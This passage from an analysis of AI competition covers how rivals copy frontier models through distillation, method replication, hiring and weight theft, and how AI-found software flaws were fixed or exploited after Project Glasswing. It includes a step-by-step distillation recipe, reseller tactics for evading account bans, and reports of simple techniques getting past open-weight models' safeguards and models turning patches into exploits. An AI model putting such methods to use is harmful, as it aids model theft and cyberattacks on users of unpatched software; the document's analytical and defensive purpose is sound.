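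A month's lead is also worth more when progress is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is its main finding as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At that rate, a four-month lag represents as much progress as about eight months did at the earlier pace, or five to twelve months across the plausible range. Outsiders can't check the estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

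## How quickly a rival can copy a frontier model

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones while using far fewer chips. One reason is that a follower can train on the answers of the leader's model, rebuild the leader's methods, hire its researchers or steal the model itself, rather than discover everything again.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). A developer that wanted to copy a rival's programming skills could proceed as follows:

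1. Open accounts with the rival, or buy access through a reseller.
2. Send the teacher tens of thousands of programming tasks.
3. Save the answers, and the reasoning behind them if the teacher reveals it.
4. Throw out the bad answers, for instance by running the code.
5. Train the student to predict each saved answer piece by piece. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the student's weights slightly to make the teacher's text more likely.
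6. Test the student, see what it still does badly, and write more tasks of that kind.

The developer does not need the teacher model's weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains that distillation, strictly speaking, means training on the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible outputs. Someone with an ordinary account usually sees only the words the teacher produces, so each answer provides less information for training.

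AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small project from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

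A teacher model can also clean up training data or grade the student's work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from CNAS, another Washington think tank, points out that any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very good one to judge whether a whole program has been converted to another programming language without losing a feature.

### What distillation is worth

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to write about 800,000 examples (some 4 billion tokens) and trained smaller Qwen models on them. Epoch AI lists the results on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one set of science questions (GPQA). Size here means the number of weights a model uses for each token.

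| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored close to R1, although R1 has about 21 times as many weights (671 billion in total). The 7-billion-weight student reached 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on the two harder tests. An easy test can therefore make a small student look like a much better copy than a hard test would.

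Epoch AI also estimated how much computing the students saved in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The saving was several-fold on GPQA and far larger on MATH. This gap suggests that a single benchmark is a bad guide, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only 56 percent of the time.

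From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed for broad near-frontier ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A tenfold gap in computing between a leader and its rivals is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined. If distillation cut the computing needed fourfold, a tenfold gap would have the effect of a two-and-a-half-fold one.

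The data is cheap by comparison. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists prices of $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Fable 5. At those prices, 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000 to $200,000.

### Skills a model learns by trying

Training a student model to imitate a teacher model works best when good answers are short. On a long task, the teacher's saved work mostly shows one sensible step after another. Sooner or later the student makes a mistake that the teacher would have avoided, which puts it in a situation the examples don't cover.

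Developers deal with this through reinforcement learning. A model tries a task, such as repairing a program, many times, and an automatic check picks out the attempts that worked. Training then makes the steps in those attempts more likely. This gives the model practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but the developer needs thousands of tasks with reliable checks and enough chips to run all the attempts.

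Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that constant distillation explains much of how open-weight developers have kept up, but that it matters less as reinforcement learning grows (*Open models in perpetual catch-up*, 2026). Epoch AI likewise expects followers to need their own reinforcement learning.

A follower can still use the leader's model to write the practice tasks and mark the attempts. But the attempts run on the follower's own chips, so a shortage of chips hurts most at this stage. That would explain why AISI found open-weight models further behind on long network attacks than on short hacking tasks. Another possible explanation, which CNAS offers for a similar pattern, is that developers with limited resources concentrated on other skills.

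### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. The company traced the accounts through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot, one of the three developers.

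The three developers' shares were very unequal. The table converts exchanges to tokens at 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Lambert, and compares the result with the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1.

| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with the R1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8.5 times |
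| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |

MiniMax took enough Claude output to matter, but the DeepSeek traffic that Anthropic found would explain little of DeepSeek's progress. The figures cover only what Anthropic detected. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, so a company distilling a rival's models can switch to a better one almost immediately.

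On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six developers: the three Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

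That last claim suggests how fast distillation can be. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, only 37 days after Fable 5 first came out, and the June cutoff kept Fable 5 off sale for about 19 of those days. If the agencies are right, Moonshot collected and used the data within those 37 days. Nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion weights from scratch in that time, so Fable 5's answers can have influenced only the last stages of Kimi K3's training.

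Part of the advisory is less plausible. The agencies list the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the dates they give for the distillation are wrong.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says frontier developers routinely use it on their own models, but it objects to rivals training on Claude without permission, which its terms forbid. Science and Technology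 Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) argues that Chinese progress increasingly comes from Chinese inventions, and that secretive American companies face far less scrutiny over their own use of such techniques.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers were also using distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

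Testing whether distillation is worthwhile would require a developer to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outsider has. It infers that distillation must be worthwhile because such capable companies would otherwise be making a remarkable mistake. The low price of the data weakens that inference. Even at Opus 4.8's list price, MiniMax's 130 billion tokens would have cost about $3 million, which a company might well spend for a modest improvement.

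### Rebuilding a method

A rival can also work out how the leader made its model and repeat the method. With o1-preview, released in September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could get much better at mathematics and science by reasoning at length before it answered, but it kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scored close to o1 on mathematics and science tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the computing that o1 did, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch AI has also heard secondhand that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

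Followers benefited partly from knowing that the method worked. Once a competitor has shown results, a developer can justify spending heavily on an idea, even without the details. A team of academics similarly followed AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They knew only its general design, but within seven months they had a system that scored 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Their system took roughly half as much computing.

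Matching a whole model takes longer than rebuilding one method. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, about twice as long as DeepSeek needed to match o1 on a few tests. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would have to train a model with it. Epoch AI uses three months as an illustrative figure for this step, and the leader keeps working meanwhile. Followers also have to experiment to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

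Some followers may buy the same training data as the leader. The AI Proem newsletter *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays an unverified story from people in the industry, in which a leading American developer pays about $10 million for expert-written training data on condition that the seller offers it to nobody else for a month or two. Chinese developers then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million. If the story is true, a lag of a few months is the exclusive period plus the time needed to buy the data and train on it.

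Followers also save each other work. Once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's skills and published the result, others can build on it without contacting an American company. American developers can study those publications too, so they benefit from what followers invent.

### Hiring people

A researcher who changes jobs brings knowledge that no outsider can get by questioning a model, such as which promising ideas failed and which settings made a training run crash. The new employer can skip those experiments. But the researcher cannot bring the chips, and their knowledge of the former employer's work ends on the day they leave.

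Hiring also tends to favour the leader. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Some researchers do leave leading companies for poorer ones, such as those who went from OpenAI to Mistral, but the leaders also hire researchers from their rivals.

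Secrets can get out without anyone changing jobs. Lambert says people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers discuss their companies' latest technical secrets with friends after work. These conversations help American competitors first. Some leaks are crimes. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

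### Stealing the weights

Theft is the fastest route, because the thief gets the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed case, but a theft can go undetected and a victim may keep quiet. CNAS says American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights, and it sees distillation as a way around those defences.

A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer a file the size of GLM-5.2 in under three and a half hours. A thief who stole the file would get everything the model had learned by trial and error, which distillation copies poorly. The thief could also remove the safeguards, read the model's hidden reasoning, and see the probabilities behind every word, which would make it much easier to distill the model into the thief's own models.

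A thief could get a model before the leader's customers do. Someone who stole Mythos Preview's weights as soon as Anthropic's staff could use the model would have had them 105 days before the public release of Fable 5. Distillation can't give a rival this head start because it requires access to the model being copied.

The thief would not get the training data, the methods or the leader's next model, and would still need chips to run the stolen one. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. A small military hacking unit could manage with far fewer chips than a company serving the public, so theft would help a government most in the contests where a short lead matters most. The thief would immediately start falling behind again, but more slowly if it could use the stolen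 model in its own research.

### What countermeasures cost the leader

The mildest defence is to find distillers' accounts and close them. Developers look for huge numbers of similar prompts, accounts that share payment details, and new accounts that run at full capacity immediately. Distillers respond by using resellers that spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. CNAS reports that the Chinese reseller CloseAI lists bans among its normal operating expenses.

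Developers can't see all the traffic either. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon's cloud sends requests to Amazon, which promises not to share them with Anthropic. American companies are also unsure how much they may tell each other about suspicious customers without breaking privacy and competition law. CNAS wants the government to clarify this and impose sanctions on resellers. Uren (2026) doubts in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that Washington's plans will frighten Chinese developers.

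Blocking would have to be nearly perfect to keep a developer from collecting enough data for distillation. If Anthropic had stopped 95 percent of MiniMax's traffic, MiniMax would still have collected 6.5 billion tokens, more than DeepSeek used to distil R1. Partial blocking would be more effective against a developer that wanted many different skills or needed a teacher model to grade millions of attempts.

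The three security agencies also advise American developers to subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. This could harm honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million business customers, 2,000 of them distillers. A detector that catches 90 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 1,800 distillers and 9,980 honest customers. About 85 percent of the customers given worse answers would be honest, and they wouldn't know why their answers had got worse.

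Hiding a model's reasoning keeps some of the most useful training material from developers who train their own models on its output. It also makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached an answer. The protection is only partial, because a developer can ask the model to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude.

A developer can slow copying much more by keeping its best model for itself or a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Distillers then have to learn from an older model. But the developer gives up sales, which pay for research and chips, and its other customers have to work with the older model too. A developer with close American competitors may lose those customers permanently.

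Limits on chips affect distillation as well as ordinary training, because a rival needs chips to train on the answers it collects. They should affect reinforcement learning most, because a rival has to run its own model's attempts at tasks. But they also make distillation more attractive, since a developer with few chips gains most from having some of the computation done on American computers.

Chinese developers have found ways around the limits. Anthropic cites an American prosecution over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. American rules covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Washington announced further restrictions in November 2026. The limits cost American chipmakers sales and give Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, although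 Anthropic says Beijing was investing heavily in its own chips years before the limits began.

Anthropic believes shutting off both restricted chips and distillation could secure the 12-to-24-month lead it wants, but doesn't show how it arrived at that figure. Nobody has measured how much either contributes, so the effect could be large or small. Stopping distillation could lengthen the lead a lot if the American official who spoke to Reuters is right about it, but if the people familiar with Chinese developers are right, those developers would lose one useful method and keep several others.

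### Closing the gap or holding it steady

How much copying can shorten a lag depends on the skill. If the skill requires a new three-month training run, better copying might reduce a six-month lag to a little over three months. For skills that the follower can add at the end of training, the Kimi K3 case suggests a minimum lag of a few weeks.

A follower needs better ideas of its own or as much computing power to overtake the leader. The closer behind it is, the smaller the invention it needs to get ahead, and DeepSeek has produced several useful ones. But Epoch AI notes that most of the major advances, including reasoning models, came from developers with plenty of computing power, who can run more experiments. It thinks the gap between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has, and doubts that either will narrow much in the next two or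 three years. Tang Jie, who leads Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

Lambert thinks the best open models staying six to nine months behind is by far the most likely outcome. Copying could let them catch up only if the leader stopped improving for as long as it takes to copy its model, whether because it ran out of ideas or because it paused to make its models safe.

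## Whether defenders can use a lead in cyber security before attackers catch up

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It gave access to about 50 organisations that make or run important software, instead of selling the model. These partners in Project Glasswing were supposed to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. AISI describes such a lead as preparation time. This window opens when defenders get a new ability and closes when attackers can get it too, without safeguards.

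This window lasted about 20 weeks. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but the first open-weight one arrived less than three months later.

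### From a flaw to an installed fix

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anybody by itself. Five things have to happen before a user is safe:

1. A person or a model finds something that looks like a flaw.
2. Somebody reproduces it to confirm that it is real, and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder tells the software's maintainers in private.
4. The maintainers write a fix, test it and publish it.
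5. Users install the new version.

Someone who finds a software flaw customarily gives the maintainers up to 90 days before telling the public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains that this custom assumes nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. In open-source software, the gap often opens before the new version is released, because the maintainers add the fix to the public code first. An attacker can study the fix to work out what was wrong, which used to take scarce experts weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*).

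### Many flaws, few fixes

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered serious. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

The public record is more detailed for open-source software because Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and keeps a running count. The table combines figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

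| | August 26 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 2,096 | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

By November, reviewers had confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they had checked, so the models raised few false alarms. But the reviewers had checked only a sixth of the total. Between the two dates, they checked about 20 a day while the models added about 170. At that rate, checking the existing backlog would take more than four years.

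On November 30, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed fixes, up from 217, for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about one in eight. Much of the increase probably comes from better counting. Anthropic had said in May that it was missing fixes that maintainers made without a public notice. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had already traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), twice as many as Anthropic's own list marked as fixed.

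Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they had been flooded with worthless AI-generated reports before useful ones arrived. The serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to fix on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanning service whose reports no person has checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that a shortage of people to confirm flaws was holding the company back. The new service leaves that work to the projects' maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to judge the other nine. The 94 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how useful maintainers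 will find unchecked reports.

Waiting to disclose flaws also carries a risk, because other people's models find the same ones. Anthropic's November list contained 1,654 duplicates, and the company now sees more rediscovery. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time limit for public disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws reported from January 2027. Some serious flaws had already passed the 90-day limit without a public report. A shorter limit may hurry maintainers who have time to spare, but if others can't fix a flaw within 30 days, attackers will be able to read about it while it is still open.

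The security researcher Bruce Schneier doubted Project Glasswing early on, calling it "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He also thought it odd that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws it found, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details.

Schneier was partly right about finding flaws. Anthropic agrees that models on general sale can find large numbers of them, and in three weeks its customers used one such model, Opus 4.7, to fix more than 2,100 in their own code. Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer in building attacks. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave models 18 published Firefox fixes. Mythos Preview turned eight into working attacks, and Opus 4.8 turned two. Later counts support what Schneier said about missing fixes, though overworked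 maintainers are enough to explain why those fixes are missing.

### Firefox and other companies that fix their own code

Firefox's developers did much better. They fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. One release, Firefox 150, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped find, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for a release two versions earlier.

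Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits better ways of steering models and filtering their results, as well as the model itself. Mozilla also employs people to fix its Firefox browser, decides for itself when to release a new version, and sends updates to users automatically, a combination that few volunteer projects have.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is optimistic for defenders in the long run. Attackers have had an advantage because a skilled attacker could spend months looking for one bug, while defenders had to find all of them. That advantage shrinks if finding bugs becomes cheap for everyone. Every bug Mozilla had seen from Mythos Preview was also one that an elite human researcher could have found, which suggests that the supply of flaws is limited.

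But Firefox still had flaws in November, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). OpenAI reported them to Mozilla with suggested fixes, which makes the finding less discouraging. Each new frontier model opens another preparation window, and a developer who cleared the last batch of flaws in a month can start on the next one straight away, unlike volunteers who are still working through the spring's reports.

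Other large organisations also sped up. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many fixes as usual. So the share of open-source flaws fixed understates what defenders achieved in the window, though nobody has published a comparable figure for all the partners' own software.

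### Who was left out

The June expansion added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme reached at most one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic gave priority to software that many others depend on. It estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This priority was a sensible way to allocate scarce places, but it left out hospitals and tax offices that run their own software.

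Allied governments had little control over their access. In May, Anthropic was still planning to work with them on expanding the programme. It then announced new partners from more than 15 countries, but ten days later the American order of June 12 interrupted the work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its scheme for verified security professionals and let more defenders in (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3, including defenders who had been waiting for a place. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects with its models, which it said had already found more than 2,400 flaws. But defenders using GLM-5.3 got it at the same time as attackers, so they had no time to prepare first.

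### How fast the attackers' tools improved

In late July, the closed models still had a large lead. In the Chrome test mentioned earlier, Kimi K3 turned none of the 41 flaws into a full exploit, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The British and American testers also ran Kimi K3 on AISI's simulated 32-step network attack. It got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attacking.

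GLM-5.3 came out a month after Kimi K3 and did much better on the Chrome test, which gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit. GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent, according to the software developer who blogs as jyn, compared with 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It also reproduced 84.5 percent of the known flaws in another test, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview had "now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. GLM-5.3 may still have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview,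 given the lag of 6 to 7 months that Epoch AI measured.

Criminals had shown interest in GLM models even before GLM-5.3. In June, a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). A smaller version of GLM-5.3 runs on hardware that costs $5,000 to $15,000, by jyn's estimate, so an attacker doesn't need a data centre or an account that somebody could close.

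Chinese developers tried to limit the danger. Besides Z.ai's two-week delay, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

Removing the material set Moonshot back only about 16 days, by a rough calculation that assumes its points came evenly. Without the removal, it would have gained 57.5 points in the 99 days between the two releases, and it gave up 9.5 of them. Unlike a delay, the removal leaves a published model weaker until somebody trains it further, but other people can do that once they have the weights.

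Closed models had meanwhile improved. jyn lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100 percent on the test where GLM-5.3 scored 54, and expects Z.ai to have a model that good within about a year. Defenders with access to the newest models therefore have another temporary lead over attackers.

### When a fix shows attackers where to look

Publishing a fix can reduce the benefit of a defender's lead, because it points attackers to a flaw that their weaker model couldn't find on its own. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the newer model found 40 that the older one missed. Once the defender publishes fixes for those 40, an attacker with the older model may be able to exploit the flaws until users install the new version.

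Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly Mythos Preview could turn security fixes into working attacks. It produced its first working attack on Firefox's code within an hour and eight within about 12 hours. The Firefox fixes they studied had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them to users. The model also used 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, to build another eight attacks that gave full control of a machine and cost about $2,000 each.

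Companies often take much longer than that to update their computers. Under Microsoft's automatic system for business customers, 90 percent of machines typically have the update available after seven days, and the system forces a restart on day 11.

By October, attackers could turn public security fixes into working exploits with a model they could download. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user simply visited a web page. Each attack took at most 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

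The low price does not include preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research as a whole, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so the same attack should now be harder. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome after the researchers spent about $100,000 more, although a better model or better instructions might have succeeded.

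Firefox users were therefore still at risk in October, even though Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in April. Each new fix could give attackers information about the flaw it repaired before users received the update.

More frequent releases greatly shorten the time attackers have to exploit a flaw before the update comes out. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week. Suppose that developers publish fixes evenly over time, that each fix goes into the next release, and that an attacker needs two days to build an attack from a published fix. With monthly releases, the attacker could exploit each flaw for an average of 13 days before the update comes out. With weekly releases, the average falls to less than two days, though five out of seven fixes would still be visible long enough for the attacker to finish before the release. Keeping fixes private until release would remove this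 window, but that is difficult for projects whose developers work in public.

Some real attacks already take less than two days. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes two flaws in tools for software developers. Attackers exploited one 20 hours after its disclosure and the other in under ten hours. The attackers may not have used AI.

Owners of equipment that is hard to update benefit least from extra time to prepare. Power stations, hospitals and factories may have to wait for planned maintenance, or for a manufacturer to approve a change. jyn points out that a fixed version of Linux doesn't help an electricity grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

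### Whether the window was long enough

The window was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but far too short for most of the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned. On August 26, two days before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic's list showed fixes for 202 of 4,576 confirmed flaws, or 4 percent. If the list was missing two out of three fixes, as the later count suggests, the true share was about 13 percent.

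A longer lead would have helped less than one might expect, because maintainers fix flaws slowly. By November 30, 629 fixes had been confirmed, or fewer than three a day since April 7. At that pace, maintainers would make about 1,450 fixes in 18 months, the middle of the range that Anthropic wants for America's lead. Those fixes would cover less than a third of the flaws Anthropic has already reported to them, and the models keep finding more.

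In open-source software, then, defenders were limited by how fast they could check and fix flaws. Doubling the number of fixes a day would achieve as much as doubling the length of the lead, and governments and companies can pay for that. jyn says finding flaws is getting very cheap but fixing them is not, and wants governments and companies to fund engineers who test and install fixes, especially in hospitals and local government.

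Organisations without access to a strong model were still limited by their ability to find flaws. Counting fixes also gives every flaw equal weight, though one fix in a program that millions of people use may matter more than a hundred in obscure programs.

So far, attackers don't seem to have made much use of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 it had traced. Its report takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Attacks may also be rare because the fixes reached users in time, or because attackers had not yet had long to work with GLM-5.3. The count excludes the thousands of flaws that remain private.

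### Two discoveries in cryptography

Defenders got a different kind of chance to prepare on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. It announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public.

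A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic method is harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. In the spring, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices, that could have let attackers set up convincing fake bank websites. The maintainers could fix that flaw by correcting their code. If a method is weak, every program that relies on it has to switch to another, even if its programmers made no mistakes.

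The weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. The weaknesses have been found and the replacement standards are ready, so most of the remaining work is putting those standards into use. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027, one to seven months after the announcement, which is about how long open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking. Organisations with fewer engineers will probably take longer to switch.

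Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that neither had much of a lead over the other. If they found the same weakness, a third developer with an equally good model could probably find it too. If they found different ones, there may be more to find. Either way, keeping the methods secret protects the public only until another developer's models get that good, and rivals learn from the announcement that the search is worth the effort.

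The discoveries are much weaker evidence of how far behind the Chinese developers are. Both companies are at the American frontier, and outsiders don't know when each made its discovery. Rivals can't distil an unreleased model, and Kimi K3 did badly on very hard mathematics. Defenders may therefore have longer than they had with Mythos Preview. But if a government steals the models or the results, defenders could have no time at all.

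Some allies heard about the problem early. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cyber security agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. On December 2, three days before the companies' announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch.

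Even a quick switch may come too late for some secrets. Spies can record encrypted messages now and keep them until they can decrypt them. If the weaknesses affect the encryption used on those messages, changing to a new standard in 2027 won't protect the old recordings.

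## How quickly armed forces turn better models into an advantage

A hacking unit can use a better model almost as soon as it gets one, because it needs little besides computers. Most military work also involves aircraft, sensors, radios and people trained to work in a particular way, so a new model may take much longer to put to use.

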